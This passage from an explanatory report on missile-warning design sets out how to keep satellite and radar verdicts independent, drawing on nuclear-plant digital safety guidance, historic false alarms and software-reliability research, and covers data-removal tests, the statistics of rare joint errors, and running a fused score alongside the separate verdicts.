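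In November 2026 the NRC also asked for comments on guidance meant to encourage digital upgrades of the most important safety systems. According to Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026), the draft removes wording that seemed to stop plants from replacing reactor protection systems under a process that can avoid prior NRC approval. The NRC said that impression was mistaken. Together, the proposals would strengthen the duty to address shared failures but give plants more freedom in how they do it.

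Missile warning could copy the first part more safely than the second, because an argument based on risk needs a believable estimate of how often both channels will fail together. NRC staff write that traditional design analysis can't predict the likelihood of such failures, and missile warning has even less public data for estimating it.

### A direct line to the sensors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally requires a nuclear plant's control room to have displays and manual controls that are independent of the digital system and unlikely to fail with it. The equivalent for missile warning is a direct line to each sensor site that carries voice and basic sensor data and bypasses the fusion software. It would expose a false track created by the software, as direct sensor data did at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon in November 1979.

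The line needs its own communications equipment and power supply, and the crew at the other end needs a display of its own sensor's detections. STRATCOM's "voice tell" procedure is meant only for equipment failures. A stricter rule would let any officer on the conference ask for the sensor's own report at any time, even when all the computers appear to be working.

The telephone line requires keeping trained crews at the sites and protecting another connection from attackers. Calls also take time and could distract crews during a large raid. Sending the basic detections automatically would leave the telephone for questions that can't be answered from the data.

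### Testing whether the verdicts are separate

The simplest test is to take a recorded or simulated launch that both sensors detect, remove the radar data and rerun the launch through the system. The event should no longer count as confirmed. Engineers can then replace the radar data with noise, a frozen picture or a recording from another day. The satellite verdict should stay the same each time, to the last digit. If it changes, the radar data are affecting it.

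The same test should work in the other direction, with satellite data removed or corrupted. Engineers can repeat it thousands of times at little cost, without waiting for a rare event. They should rerun it after every software update, because retraining can change which data a model relies on. STRATCOM's 2011 instruction gave one office strict control over changes to the warning system's design, so that office would be well placed to require these tests.

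Removing data shows whether information passes between the channels, but it can't show whether both have learned the same mistake. To find that out, engineers have to measure how often the two channels are wrong together. They should compare each verdict with a known answer, such as the record of a test launch. Knight and Leveson criticised the common practice of testing two programs against each other and accepting any answer they agree on, because this hides errors the programs share.

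Joint errors are too rare to measure directly at normal thresholds. In the earlier example, two independent false reports would fall in the same half-hour about once in 57 years. Engineers could collect data faster by running copies of both channels at much lower thresholds, outside the live system. If each copy made a false report in 3 per cent of half-hours, about 16 pairs would coincide by chance each year. Finding 40 in a year would be strong evidence of a common cause. However, faint false detections may have different causes from those strong enough to pass the normal threshold, which limits this method.

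Replaying past false alarms tests how the whole chain responds to real failures. For November 1979, engineers would insert a simulated attack after the point where sensor data enter the system, and the display should show an attack that no sensor has reported. For June 1980, they would corrupt the missile counts in outgoing messages. For the Soviet alarm of 1983, they would send false launch reports through the satellite channel alone, which should produce a satellite detection without confirmation. Replaying the Kuril Islands launches of March 1980 should produce two correct detections and a warning that the impact area is uncertain.

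Engineers would have to reconstruct most of these events, because the original sensor data are old or secret. They should also keep some recent false alarms hidden from the developers, who could otherwise adjust the software to pass the famous cases. All replays should run on equipment physically separate from the live system, because in November 1979 a simulated attack appeared on live warning displays and was mistaken for a real one.

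### Why rare joint errors are hard to rule out

Suppose a designer promises that both channels will make a false report together in no more than one half-hour in a million. If the true rate were exactly one in a million, the probability of seeing no joint errors in n independent trials would be:

(1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

To show with 95 per cent confidence that the joint error rate is no higher than one in a million trials, testers need about three million trials without a joint error. If each trial is half an hour of live operation, the test would take about 171 years. If one joint error occurred, testers would need about 4.7 million trials in total to support the same claim.

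Passing a short test is weak evidence that a program is reliable. A program that passes 200 random tests, as those in Knight and Leveson's experiment had to, could still fail in about 1.5 per cent of cases at the same level of confidence.

A simulator could run three million trials quickly, but the result applies only to the conditions its designers included. If they didn't think of a particular solar reflection or software fault, running more trials won't reveal it. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that at very low failure rates, experiments can't justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They also find the other arguments for that assumption too weak to justify accepting it without proof.

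A contractor's figure for how often both verdicts are wrong together shouldn't be the only evidence that they are separate. Tests that remove or corrupt data are more convincing because they can find a fault in an afternoon. Even if a system passes them all, officers should assume that some false reports will have a common cause and treat two positive verdicts as strong evidence of an attack rather than proof.

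### The price of requiring agreement

In the earlier example, two sensors each detect 95 per cent of attacks, and their misses are independent. About 90 per cent of attacks are detected by both sensors, and 99.75 per cent by at least one. A system that reported only attacks that both detected would therefore miss nearly one in ten, compared with one in 400 for a system that reported any detection. This is a strong reason to report a single detection immediately and require agreement only for the word "confirmed".

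A large raid is easier to confirm than a single missile, but perhaps not by much, because some failures make a sensor miss every missile at once. Suppose each sensor has a 4 per cent chance of being out of action and, when working, a 1 per cent chance of missing any one missile. Both sensors would then detect a single missile about 90 per cent of the time and at least part of a large raid about 92 per cent of the time. If each sensor had the same overall chance of missing a missile but its misses were independent, both would detect at least part of a three-missile attack 99.98 per cent of the time.

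A raid also raises the question of whether the radar must confirm each missile or only the raid as a whole. If it had to confirm each missile, about two in a raid of 100 would remain unconfirmed even with both sensors working. If one radar track could confirm the whole raid, a single piece of debris could appear to confirm 100 false satellite detections. The display should instead show how many missiles each sensor reports and how many the radar should have been able to detect by then.

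Requiring both sensors to detect an attack can leave far more than 10 per cent of attacks unconfirmed when radar coverage comes late. Radar cannot confirm a missile until it clears the horizon, however good the radar is. STRATCOM can also grade radar coverage green when it includes only 75 per cent of the threat area. If attacks were equally likely from every part of that area and satellites covered all of it, the two sensors would both detect only about 68 per cent of attacks.

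A destroyed radar is a harder case, because an enemy could prevent confirmation by attacking one site. A better rule than dropping the radar requirement is to keep the meaning of "confirmed" unchanged and tell the president why confirmation is unavailable, since the president can still act on the satellite report. Dropping the requirement whenever a radar failed would remove the enemy's incentive to attack it, but a radar fault and a false satellite report could then pass as a confirmed attack.

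Other sensors may fill part of the gap. A second radar might detect the missile later in its flight. If a nuclear explosion had destroyed the first radar, orbiting detonation sensors should detect the explosion, providing evidence from a different physical effect. The warning system needs such fallbacks anyway, since STRATCOM expects parts of it to keep working through every phase of a nuclear war, with performance declining gradually.

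### Running fused and separate verdicts together

A fair objection to strict separation is that it discards useful information. Suppose each sensor must reach +5 on the logarithmic scale used earlier to report a detection, but a faint missile produces only +4 on each. Neither sensor reports anything, but if the two readings are independent, together they multiply the odds of an attack by about 3,000. With a prior of one in 10,000, as in the earlier crisis example, the probability of an attack would be about 23 per cent, and officers relying only on the separate verdicts would not know that anything had happened.

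The system can avoid this by running a fused model beside the separate verdicts. The table shows how officers could use all three results.

| Satellite verdict | Radar verdict | Fused score | What officers report or do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | Detected | High | Confirmed by two kinds of sensor |
| Detected | Could not have detected it yet | High | Satellites only, with the time when radar should detect it |
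| Detected | Found nothing | High | Unconfirmed, because the sensors disagree |
| Found nothing | Found nothing | High | No detection, but both crews re-examine their data |
| Detected | Detected | Low | Two detections, but officers check that they match |

The fourth row recovers most of the information that strict separation would lose. The last row is also useful because a low score may mean the software has paired a real launch with an unrelated radar track.

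Running the separate channels alongside the fused model costs more than running either system alone, since engineers have to build, test and protect both. The experiments with car sensors suggest that the extra computing time would be small. A greater risk is that officers will look first at the fused score and ignore the rest, because people readily follow automated advice. Showing the two sensor verdicts first, and more prominently, should help.

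The sensor crews should not see the fused score until they have recorded their own verdicts. Otherwise the score could influence a radar operator, whose verdict would then depend partly on the satellites even if the two systems shared no hardware, code or training data.
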